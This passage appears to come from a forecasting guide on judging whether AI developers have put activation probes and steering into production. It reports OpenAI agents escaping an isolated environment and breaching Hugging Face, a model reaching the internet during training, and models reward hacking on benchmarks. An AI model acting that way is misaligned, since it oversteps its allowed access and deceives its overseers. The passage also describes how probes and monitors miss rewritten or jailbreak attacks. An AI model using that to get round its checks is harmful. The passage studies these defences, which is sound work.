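The training set had only 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team took the harmless training prompts from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another. They chose thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. This is a more realistic test than a random split because a live probe also has to classify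 text unlike its training data.

Some of the harmless prompts came from real users, with personal information removed. Scoring them afterwards is offline replay, like scoring the stored Claude conversations in the Opus 4.6 audit, so it fails the traffic test.

The table compares a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, the probe the team selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify text.

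| Type of error | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Flags a harmless long prompt | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses an attack in a long prompt | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses a multi-turn attack | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
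| Misses an attack that uses a known jailbreak | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe is far better than the simple one and comparable to Flash. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but in their table every probe has a higher weighted error than Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

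### Why long prompts defeat a simple probe

The team made the long attacks by putting a harmful request at the start, at the end, or shortly before the end of a very long prompt and filling the rest with code from public repositories. Harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Suppose a prompt has a million tokens, including a 100-token harmful request. Each token in the request scores 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 the prompt would score without the request, so the mean linear probe does not flag it.

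The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. In the example, any window inside the harmful request averages 5, however much code surrounds the request.

Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because every harmless token is another chance for a high score. One variant that used its highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of one odd token. The team could also have trained directly on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

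The test of long attacks probably used fewer prompts than the 1,718 the paper lists. The published rates fit a set of 231 prompts, of which the linear probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed 7. The team apparently counted the 1,718 before removing prompts that overlapped with its training data. With 231 prompts, the selected probe's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 6%, and that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the two probes.

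Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. For the last kind of attack in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and the selected probe missed more than two in five of them.

### The cascade result

Kramár and colleagues also tested the two-threshold cascade described earlier. The probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than either alone. At the setting with the lowest error, Flash classified about 8% of prompts according to one figure, but about 3% according to an appendix. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

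As in Anthropic's cascade, the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so past a certain point, passing more prompts to Flash raised the error.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the team plotted results for different thresholds directly on the test data. The saving is clear, since the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

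### What the paper establishes about deployment

Kramár and colleagues make the deployment claim in only a few sentences. They write in the abstract that their findings "have informed the successful deployment" of probes against misuse in "user-facing instances of Gemini". They add in the introduction that these probes target cyberattacks and are in production. In the acknowledgements, they thank a Google group called the Gemini Introspection workstream for adding probes to production versions of Gemini.

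The study could have "informed" the deployment without supplying the deployed probe. Google's engineers could have learned from it that averaging fails on long prompts, then built a probe with a different design, layer or training set. The 3.03% miss rate is therefore for an experimental probe, and the live probe's rate could be higher or lower.

The main text and appendices don't identify the product, the start date or the probe that Google deployed. They also omit the live threshold, the action that follows a flag, the share of traffic and the live error rate. The table applies the four tests to the remaining evidence, using the default minimum of 10% of requests for 30 days.

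| Test | What the paper gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | "Probes", defined as small models trained on hidden states | Passes |
| Traffic | "User-facing instances", with no share or period | The requests qualify, but the minimums are unproven |
| Effect | "Misuse mitigation", with no action named | Unproven |
| Evidence | A public paper by named staff | Enough to show that probes run, but not that they meet the other tests |

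There is a decent argument that the probes pass the effect test anyway. Kramár and colleagues define misuse mitigations as techniques that prevent malicious users from carrying out attacks, and a probe that only records scores doesn't do that. It would also be odd to call a trial "successful" if nobody used its results.

But "mitigation" may only describe the tool's purpose. In describing its experimental setup, the team writes that a developer "can" respond to a high score, but doesn't report what Google does. Anthropic's conflicting statements about its December run also show how easily "deployment" can describe a shadow run. Google probably does act on the flags, but a resolver can't tell from the paper whether it blocks responses, sends prompts to a second classifier or reviews accounts.

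Google probably does not refuse every prompt the selected probe flags, because the probe's false-alarm rate in the experiments was 0.7%. At that rate, a service would refuse 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts, 14 times the total flag rate of Anthropic's cascade in December. Google may have chosen a higher threshold, added a second classifier or decided not to block at all. Any of these would make the live error rates differ from the published ones.

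A question that asks only whether Google "has run an activation probe on user-facing Gemini" could therefore resolve Yes based on the paper. A question that applied all four tests should stay open until Google publishes more. A model card or safety report could supply the missing evidence if it identified the model, the requests the probe screens and what happens when it flags one, but not if it only mentioned "classifiers".

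### What "production-ready" means

The title of the Gemini paper calls its probes "production-ready", which in the paper amounts to a standard of quality: the probe takes little compute, seldom flags ordinary prompts and handles the kinds of text that a live service receives. The term doesn't mean the probe can protect a service by itself, as the results on rewritten attacks show.

Describing a probe as "production-ready", "production-grade", "production-critical" or "scalable" doesn't establish that it has been deployed. A company can have a production-ready probe and never switch it on, or put a poor probe into production because it needs some protection quickly. A resolver can delete these adjectives from an announcement and look at what remains. "We built a production-ready probe for our chatbot" becomes "we built a probe for our chatbot", which leaves open whether any customer's request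 has reached the probe.

"Production" can also refer to the model rather than the probe, so "a probe on a production model" could describe either an offline test or a live safeguard.

### Grades of evidence

| Kind of source | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Which safeguards a named model has at a stated date | Uses broad terms such as "classifiers" |
| Dated statement by the developer | Whatever the developer states about its own service | Leaves out the share of traffic or the action taken |
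| Outside audit | Whether the developer's account matches its systems | The developer influences what auditors see and publish |
| Statement by a named customer | That the customer uses the tool in its own live service | The customer may not know how the tool works |
| Press paraphrase | That the developer probably made a claim of this kind | Qualifications disappear |
| Vendor's launch or sales page | That a product is on offer | Doesn't establish that anybody uses it |

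The order is only a default, because a precise blog post is better evidence than a vague system card. Any of the first four can be enough if it covers the facts in question. A press paraphrase can be enough if it attributes a specific claim to the developer and no first-hand source contradicts it. A vendor's launch page shouldn't be enough by itself.

Outside audits could become the best source of evidence, since an auditor could check whether a flag stops a response. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, both companies have promised to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.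 OpenAI and Anthropic also keep considerable control over which risks outsiders examine and what becomes public. An audit that confirms a probe's effect would be strong evidence, but an audit might not mention probes just because it covered other things.

Several sources can also rest on a single statement. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of research papers, concludes from the Google DeepMind and Anthropic papers that probes are now a "deployed component" of frontier safety systems. That is a fair reading of the two papers, but the roundup is not separate confirmation because it relies on the same statements.

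News articles also leave out detail. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth writes that Anthropic "already uses probes as guardrails" that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. This agrees with the Fable 5 card, but the sentence doesn't include a model, date or share of traffic. A resolver should use the article to find the card, then cite the card.

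### OpenAI's probes

OpenAI described its activation probes in a post on 29 October 2026. The post followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's probes look for signs that a model is violating its developer's standards, for example by deceiving people or acting without permission, whereas the Gemini probes look for users who want help with an attack.

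NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system's layers. Probes screen the activity first and are set to accept some false alarms in order to catch more problems. A model then reviews the activity they pass on, reading the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the model flags something, an investigative agent examines the case in more depth. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, a further automated investigation can check sensitive cases against network records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

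OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, because it is still studying whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes flag 20,000 of a million items, for example, the random sample adds 49,000 of the other 980,000. If the reviewer finds 10 serious cases in that sample, OpenAI can estimate that the probes missed about 200 in total. The remaining 931,000 items get no further review, so OpenAI relies on the probes alone to screen them.

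The mechanism meets the criteria. The effect does too, because a flag can lead to an investigation and a human response. It is harder to establish that the probes run on customers' requests. Diario TI reports that the monitoring system covers training, evaluations, internal use and, with adjustments, part of external use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company monitors its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings".

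Both statements are about the monitoring system as a whole, but some monitored activity bypasses the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model. According to NDTV Profit, this includes frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding success, and internal traffic to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI can therefore monitor a product without running a probe on it, and the "adjustments" for external use could include leaving the probes out.

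One omitted detail can change how a case looks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes as the first layer, then lists frontier training runs, evaluations and internal Codex use as things OpenAI monitors. A reader could easily conclude that probes screen all three, and might then resolve a question about probes on internal Codex traffic as Yes. According to NDTV Profit's fuller account, the correct answer is No.

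OpenAI's two examples of success provide little evidence about the probes. In one, the company replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The test was an offline replay of an internal evaluation, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of it. In the other, the system took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet from a training run in September. If frontier training runs already skipped the probes in September, another layer must have caught the model.

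On this evidence, OpenAI probably runs probes on some customers' traffic, but a careful resolver would not yet answer Yes to a question that requires it. The first place to look for the missing fact is OpenAI's October post, because the press accounts paraphrase it. The company's system cards may also help, but only some parts of them are relevant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the GPT-6.2 cards as covering, for instance, tests of whether agents attack systems outside their assigned task. Such results describe how the model behaves in a test and don't show which safeguards screen its users.

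### Goodfire and Rakuten

Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for understanding and changing models' internals, made the best-known vendor claim. Its customer was Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and the task was to find personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses, in text that Rakuten's AI agents handle. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier Goodfire product, and the list of posts on its web page dates the Rakuten research to 28 October 2025.

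The title of Goodfire's research post, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, describes a deployment, but the introduction makes the weaker claim that Goodfire "partnered with Rakuten to evaluate" its methods in a setting it calls "production-critical". An evaluation can use only stored text. Goodfire also calls the work one of the first uses of sparse autoencoders "with a production AI model", which doesn't establish whether the probes themselves were live.

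On a separate page for customers, Goodfire writes that Rakuten, with a system built for its agents, "is now able to" classify and filter personal information before later processing. This is closer to a claim of live use, but Rakuten could have the ability to filter its traffic without using it.

If the filter is live, it is easy to show that it meets the effect test, which isn't limited to misuse. Removing a customer's address before another system receives the text changes what happens to that request, even though nobody gets a refusal.

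The features have to come from the served model, and the term "sparse-autoencoder probes" doesn't establish that they do. A "custom-built system applied to their AI agents" could read those agents' activations, or it could run a separate model over their text and probe that one. Goodfire reports that the probes cost between 15 and 500 times less than language-model judges and generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes, but either arrangement could produce these results.

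The research post lists Rakuten among its authors' affiliations, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous "leading retailer" and supports the claim that the two companies did the work together. It is weaker evidence of live use, because the post describes an evaluation, and the statement that Rakuten can now filter its data comes from Goodfire. One dated sentence from Rakuten saying that the filter runs on its agents' live traffic would change the grade. Until then, the case is a good example of customer interest, but production deployment is unproven.

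### Goodfire's 2026 monitors

Goodfire's later work, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Between 50% and 96% of the attempts involved it, including cases where a model recalled a known solution from memory when told to solve the problem.

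The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They report that probes detect the signal well and catch some cases that language-model monitors miss when reading the model's written reasoning. This is useful because a model may leave its intention to cheat out of that reasoning.

The experiments fail the traffic test because the attempts came from benchmarks. Goodfire writes that the probes "enable real-time, scalable monitoring", which describes what a customer could do, and that it is still researching how to use them to reduce reward hacking. Even if a company used these monitors in every training run, that would not count as production here, because a training run has no users.

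The same reasoning applies to a method that Goodfire announced on 5 November 2026. Booth reports that the researchers gave models maths puzzles and an answer file that the models were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method uses a probe to penalise that behaviour during training. The company had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The server does not need to run the probe after training ends.

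Goodfire makes a more general claim in *Our Series B*, its funding announcement. It describes a platform that can improve models and "monitor them in production", and says it deploys the platform with customers. A forecaster can infer that Goodfire wants to sell live monitoring and may already do so. But the platform has several uses, including scientific research, so a customer could use it without running a live monitor. To count such a case, a resolver would need to know who the customer is, which model is monitored and which requests the probe reads.

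### What silence shows

A forecaster will often find no mention of "probe" or "activation" in a developer's latest system card. How much that absence should change a forecast depends on how likely the developer was to mention a probe if it had one.

Suppose a forecaster initially thinks it 50% likely that a developer runs a probe on user traffic. If developers with probes mention them in their cards 90% of the time, a card that doesn't mention one lowers the probability to about 9%. If they mention them only 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5%.

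The lower figure is probably more accurate for large developers. Google announced its probes in a research paper without naming the product, which suggests it saw no need to describe them fully. Developers can also redact such details under the California and New York laws. Because wording varies, a search should also include "classifier", "hidden states", "internal representations" and "monitor". A reader still has to check the matching passage to learn what the tool does.

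The same caution applies to Meta and xAI. A card that doesn't mention activation-based safeguards is weak evidence that the company has none. A mention of "input filters" doesn't establish whether those filters use activations. The card's date also matters, because a developer can add a probe after publishing it.

When a model has open weights, a question about a probe on it, such as "a probe on Kimi K3", should name the service as well as the model. Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model and attach a probe, as Goodfire did in its experiments. The developer's model card describes the model at release, so it can't cover everything that hosting companies add later. A probe on the developer's own chatbot also doesn't protect people who use the same model through another host.

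Under the evidence test, the question resolves No if a thorough search finds no public evidence of a deployment. The resolver should record which documents the search covered and their dates. The forecaster has to estimate separately the chance that a company will use a probe and the chance that, if it does, it will describe the probe publicly in time. If these are 80% and 40%, the forecast should be 32%.

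## Applying the tests to steering

A company can run a probe on live requests without changing the model's answers. Steering works by changing the answer, so to test it without affecting users, the company has to generate a second, steered answer and not show it to them.

### What a shadow run of steering can measure

Suppose Larkfield's chatbot writes 400 tokens for each of its million daily requests. Shadowing a steering vector on all of them would require generating another 400 million tokens a day, whereas shadowing a probe adds almost no computation. The steered and unsteered runs can share some of the work on the prompt, since a vector added at layer 15 doesn't change the output of earlier layers. But once the two answers differ by a token, the server has to compute everything after that twice.

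Users also never see the steered answers, so their follow-up messages respond to the ordinary ones. If a user writes "make that shorter", the steered copy has to shorten an answer it didn't write. A shadow run therefore tests steering one reply at a time, and it can't show how users would have reacted to the steered answers.

A search model at Roblox, the games platform, shows the limit of shadow testing, although it doesn't use steering. According to *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), the model ran in shadow on live traffic for a week. Half of its responses took less than 200 milliseconds, 99% less than 400, and no request failed. To learn whether players benefited, Roblox had to use some of the model's output in a four-day A/B test with 10% of traffic in each group. Game plays that began with a search rose by 0.34%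 per user.

A developer therefore has good reason to skip the shadow run and try steering on a small share of customers. Short live trials are probably more common for steering than for probes, so the traffic test's minimum share and period matter more for steering.

Steering run in shadow fails the effect test, as a probe would. Steering has no equivalent of passive monitoring. Once users receive the steered answers, it nearly always passes the effect test. Even a weak vector is likely to change a long answer. If it changes the choice of token 2% of the time, a 300-token answer has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one change.

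### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found a feature that became active when the model read about the bridge or saw a picture of it, and they increased its activation. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross.

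Features come from the sparse autoencoders described earlier. An autoencoder also learns a direction dᵢ for each feature i, which it uses to rebuild the activation from the features. A common way to hold a feature at a chosen value s is to compute

h′ = h + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's current value. If the text has nothing to do with the bridge, fᵢ is 0, and with s = 10 the server adds 10dᵢ. If the text is already about the bridge and fᵢ is 6, the server adds only 4dᵢ. This is the steering formula from earlier with v = dᵢ, except that α changes from token to token.

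Golden Gate Claude passes the mechanism test. Anthropic distinguishes the method from a system prompt and fine-tuning, and calls it a change to the model's "internal activations". Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, adds that the change happened "during inference" (while the model was answering). When he asked the model for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The effect and the evidence are equally clear, so the remaining test is traffic. Anyone could open claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and click a picture of the bridge. Most people presumably did so for fun, which is a purpose of their own, so these were user requests. But the model was online for only 24 hours.

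| What the question requires | Does Golden Gate Claude count? |
|---|---|
| Any steered answers to the public | Yes |
| Steering on 10% of the steered model's own requests, for 30 days | No, because it ran for one day |
| Steering on 10% of claude.ai's requests, on any one day | Unknown, because Anthropic's announcement gives no count |

Under the default tests, the answer is No only because of the minimum period. A question without one would have to resolve Yes because of a single day in 2024, and many forecasters would consider that unfair. They would object that Anthropic was only demonstrating a technique. The discussion of purpose below addresses this objection.

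### Services that let customers steer

Goodfire's Ember, which Balsam and colleagues announced in December 2024, offered steering as a paid service. It ran two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, on Goodfire's servers. According to Goodfire's documentation, a customer could find features, edit them to make a variant of the model, and save the variant to reload later. The interface for generating text was compatible with OpenAI's, so a company whose product already used that format could have switched with little new code.

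A customer's live use of this function should count as a production deployment, for example when a shop uses a steered variant to answer its own customers, but offering the function should not. A rule based on availability, like California's for models, would count a service on the day it opened, before any customer had sent a request.

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* gives two examples of what an engineer could build with steering, but doesn't name a company that had built either. In the first, a company with ten customer segments adjusts how concise and technical the answers are for each segment, instead of maintaining ten prompts. In the second, a customer service agent offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry.

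The uses that Goodfire reported were mostly research. Balsam and colleagues invited AI researchers to use Ember for alignment work and named three early partners, Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a company that tests models for weaknesses. Partners were activating features to improve results on safety benchmarks, studying scientific models and examining how models handle personal information. Goodfire also built a model variant that strengthened a refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak, and tested it on prompts from a public dataset. This steering fails the traffic test if it ran only on benchmarks and test prompts. Goodfire says its later work with Rakuten used probes rather than steering, apparently on a separate "sidecar" model.

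Ember's standard terms suited experiments better than large products. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, reports a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. That allows 72 million tokens a day, or 72,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each. This would cover 7.2% of Larkfield's traffic, below the 10% minimum. Price was not an obstacle, since those requests would cost about $137 a day at the larger model's rate of $1.90 per million tokens. A smaller product could have run entirely on Ember, and Goodfire may have raised the limit for some customers.

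Other services raise the same question. Neuronpedia, a website for studying models' features, has also enabled steering on Llama 3.3 70B. It promoted its tools for that model as ready in time for researchers to answer reviewers at the ICLR conference, so most of its users are probably studying the model. Contrary Research describes the products of Wisent, another start-up, as filters that a customer can push to production "in minutes". This is a claim about how easy deployment would be, and it isn't evidence that any customer has done it.

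The case that came closest to a real product involved Tilde, a start-up that released its own steering software a week before Ember. A company was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks, and wanted the tests to avoid regexes, a compact notation for matching text. Marks recounts in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Tilde used sparse-autoencoder features to detect when the model was about to use a regex and steer it away. Marks thought this might be the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that somebody had outside research. However, Tilde ran the demonstration on a research copy of a model, and the company had not put the method into production when Tilde described it, so the case fails the traffic test.

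Goodfire has since deprecated Ember's public interface and API, according to a note it added to its feature-steering post in February 2026. Its current platform, Silico, is available on request, and Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a platform for training, understanding and debugging models. A customer could still steer a live product with Goodfire's help, but a resolver would need confirmation from the customer, or from Goodfire if it named the customer. The question should also specify whose deployment it is about. If a shop uses another company's steering service to answer its customers, the shop has put steering into production, even though the other company runs the server.

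### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that, unlike those for hacking and biology, was hidden from users. It covered requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the chips or software that train them. According to the system card paragraph quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would keep answering such requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

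Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports critics' view that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds the complaint that academics who benchmark the model couldn't know whether they were measuring it at full strength. Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that such requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

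*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because users can probe it for gaps. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic ship quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic apologised and called this the wrong trade-off.

### Whether Anthropic steered Fable 5 for its users

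The hidden safeguard almost certainly ran on some users' requests. In the revised system card of 11 June, Anthropic mentions "the version of these safeguards we launched" and says it has since been replaced. Anthropic also used the past tense in its apology ("We went with invisible safeguards"), though several accounts call the safeguard a plan. If the service handled a million requests a day, a safeguard affecting 0.03% of them would have weakened about 600 answers in two days. Anthropic hasn't published the exact hour of the change.

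It is much less clear that those answers involved steering. The original card named steering vectors only as one of three possible methods. The other two were prompt modification and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The card introduced the list with "such as", so the method could also have been something else. The revised card describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which would fit all three.

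| Method | What the server changes for a flagged request | Fits "runtime modification" | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The text that the model reads | Yes | Fails |
| Steering vectors | The activations | Yes | Passes |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | The parameters, by switching in the extra ones | Yes, if the switch happens request by request | Fails |

The revised card contains one piece of weak evidence about the mechanism. Anthropic writes that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" in "deployed Claude Mythos 5 instances". (Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.) Steering that is too strong often breaks a model's text, so the failures are consistent with steering. But badly trained extra parameters could cause the same failures, and Anthropic compares them to a problem it had documented in an earlier model, Claude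 Mythos Preview. The passage also doesn't establish whether the "deployed" instances were answering staff, trusted partners or test prompts.

Later accounts can overstate the evidence. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's list correctly but summarises it as a plan to "modify queries and use steering". The list uses "or", so the summary makes steering sound certain when it was only one of the options. A resolver who found only the summary could easily answer Yes.

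The public sources don't establish that Anthropic steered Fable 5 on user traffic, so the mechanism is unproven. The case also fails the default minimum period, since the safeguard lasted days at most. The visible safeguard that replaced it is a form of blocking, like Fable 5's cyber safeguard, and involves no steering. Anthropic's main API returns a refusal by default, with a category for the reason.

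For steering, the minimum share of traffic should apply to the requests that the trigger screens, not only those that are steered. If a classifier screens every request and the server then steers 0.03% of them, the steering covers 0.03% of traffic under the rule used for probes and fails a 10% minimum. Any steering that targets rare misuse would fail in the same way, however long it ran. Only steering that is always on, such as a vector for a friendlier tone, could pass. The rule should differ because questions about probes are usually about how much traffic a company trusts a probe to read, whereas questions about steering are about whether a company will send customers responses produced with altered activations. A safeguard that any request can trigger is good evidence that the company will do so.

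Fable 5 also shows why steering is harder than blocking for outsiders to document. A blocked user sees a message and can post it online, while a user who gets a weakened answer may just think the model is bad at the task. If the safeguard cut the success rate on some kind of problem from 70% to 50%, an outsider would need about 90 attempts with the safeguard and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public has no version without the safeguard. Even a clear result would show only that something weakens the answers, and any of the three methods could be responsible.

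A developer's own statement is therefore almost essential, but the developer can later remove it. Anthropic's revised card no longer includes the paragraph that named steering vectors. The wording survives in matching quotations by Willison, Zvi and Interconnects. A resolver should save a dated copy of any system card that a question might depend on.

### Later statements by frontier developers

As of mid-November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have stated publicly that it steers a released model while the model answers customers. Anthropic's cards discuss steering in tests. The Fable 5 card, like the Opus 4.6 audit, covers steering that suppresses a model's awareness of being evaluated. It also covers a study of steering against "grader awareness", a model's recognition that something will score its work. A search of the card for "steering" finds these passages, and none concerns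 customers.

This silence is only moderate evidence that nobody does it, because users cannot see steering and developers have no general duty to describe it. Developers also have ordinary reasons to choose other methods. In the 2025 benchmark *AxBench*, prompting outperformed every steering method on two small Google models, and fine-tuning came second. Results on small models may not carry over to Claude or Gemini, but a developer that can get the behaviour it wants by editing a prompt has little reason to alter activations. The reaction to Fable 5 gives developers a further reason to avoid hidden steering, but it matters less for steering that a company announces, such as a slider for how formal the answers are.

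### Whether purpose belongs in the definition

The traffic test already depends on why the sender makes a request. Golden Gate Claude is the best argument that the developer's reason for steering should matter too. Anthropic called it "a research demonstration only" and said that the goal was to let people see the impact of its interpretability work. Nobody depended on it. "Production" normally implies that a company has committed to keeping something working, and a demonstration doesn't involve that commitment.

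But purpose is a poor test because it is hard for a resolver to judge. Anthropic lists Golden Gate Claude under "Product" in its news index, while the research behind it is under "Interpretability". A resolver applying a rule that excludes research demos would have to decide which label to use.

The purpose of Fable 5's safeguard is even harder to classify. In the system card, Anthropic justifies it on safety grounds, citing the danger of speeding up developers who may not take comparable precautions. But Anthropic also notes that using Claude to build competing models already breaks its terms of service, and in a later heading it calls the same measures "competitive use safeguards". Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopolistic behaviour. If a question counted only steering "for safety",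 the answer would depend on which reading the resolver found more convincing.

The share and period tests settle most of the cases that a purpose rule would settle, and a resolver can check them against dates and descriptions. Golden Gate Claude fails the period test, and Fable 5's hidden safeguard would too, even if Anthropic confirmed that it used steering vectors. If Anthropic had kept Golden Gate Claude online for a year because people liked it, it would have been a product feature, whatever the announcement called it.

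A website built to demonstrate steering could stay up for years and steer every request. It would still pass the tests if the resolver could treat it as the product. The question can prevent this by naming the product, or by excluding services whose main function is to let users study or edit a model's internals. Anyone can check whether that exclusion applies by using the service.

A forecaster who cares only about safety can likewise specify the steering's function instead of its motive. The question could require steering that "makes the model less able or less willing to help with a stated category of requests". This would exclude steering that only makes the tone friendlier. A confirmed version of the Fable 5 safeguard would meet this criterion whether Anthropic's reason was safety, competition or both.

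## Writing a forecasting question and resolving it

A question writer has to turn the four tests into text that a stranger can apply months later. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. "Deploy" is at least as ambiguous, and so is "available", which caused trouble in a 2023 question about Microsoft's search engine.

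### A dispute over "available to the public"

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will Microsoft's AI-powered “new Bing” be available to the public* had a deadline of 30 April 2023. Microsoft was admitting people from a waitlist, so the administrators clarified that the answer would be Yes if Microsoft removed the waitlist, even if the company still called the product a preview.

Microsoft then began admitting nearly everyone as soon as they signed up, but still called the process a waitlist. On 19 March it changed its page's main button from "Join the Waitlist" to "Sign in to chat". The administrators decided that this amounted to removing the waitlist and judged the condition met, though they acknowledged that Microsoft hadn't confirmed the removal and that the situation wasn't clear cut.

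The final forecast, from 114 people, was 62% Yes. Some of the remaining 38% probably reflected doubt about how the administrators would read their own rule, since by then most people who wanted the new Bing could use it. The clarification depended on Microsoft's label for the process, and a rule about how long a new user had to wait would have been easier to apply.

Metaculus's checklist for approving questions warns against making the answer depend on somebody saying particular words, unless they are formal or well-defined terms. People under pressure to make a statement often choose vague words. A developer may likewise write "classifier" or "internal signals" when it means a probe, so the criteria should accept any description that fits the definition.

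### Three wordings

The drafts below use Larkfield's chatbot as an example, and a writer would replace the company, product and dates. Any case that satisfies the strict wording also satisfies the middle one, and any case that satisfies the middle wording also satisfies the broad one, so a forecaster's three probabilities should never rise as the wording gets stricter.

The broad version asks only whether the tool has run on real requests.

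> *Will an activation probe or steering intervention run on user requests to Larkfield's chatbot between January 1, 2027 and June 30, 2027?*
>
> This question resolves Yes if such a tool runs on any share of live user requests, for any length of time, in that period. A shadow deployment counts, even if nobody acts on the tool's output.

The middle version applies the four tests with the default minimums.

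> *Will Larkfield act on an activation probe's flags, or steer its chatbot's responses to users, for at least 30 consecutive days between January 1, 2027 and June 30, 2027?*
>
> This question resolves Yes if an activation probe or steering intervention covers at least 10% of user requests to the chatbot on each of 30 consecutive days in that period. During those days, it must also either regularly send flags to a person or system that can act on the conversation or the account, or stop, refuse, reroute or alter some responses. A shadow deployment does not count.

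The strict version requires a change to responses and a statement from the company.

> *Will Larkfield report that an activation probe or steering intervention blocked or altered its chatbot's responses to users for at least 30 days between January 1, 2027 and June 30, 2027?* This question resolves Yes if an activation probe or steering intervention covers at least 10% of user requests to the chatbot on each of 30 consecutive days in that period, and if it stops, refuses, reroutes or alters some responses to people outside Larkfield during those days. Reviewing conversations later or acting against accounts does not count. Larkfield must describe the probe or intervention, its coverage and its effect in its own dated documents. A phrase such as "all traffic" is enough to establish coverage.

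None of the titles contains the word "deploy". Metaculus advises writers to make the title match the conditions and to put the tedious details in fine print. The following rules belong under whichever version the writer chooses:

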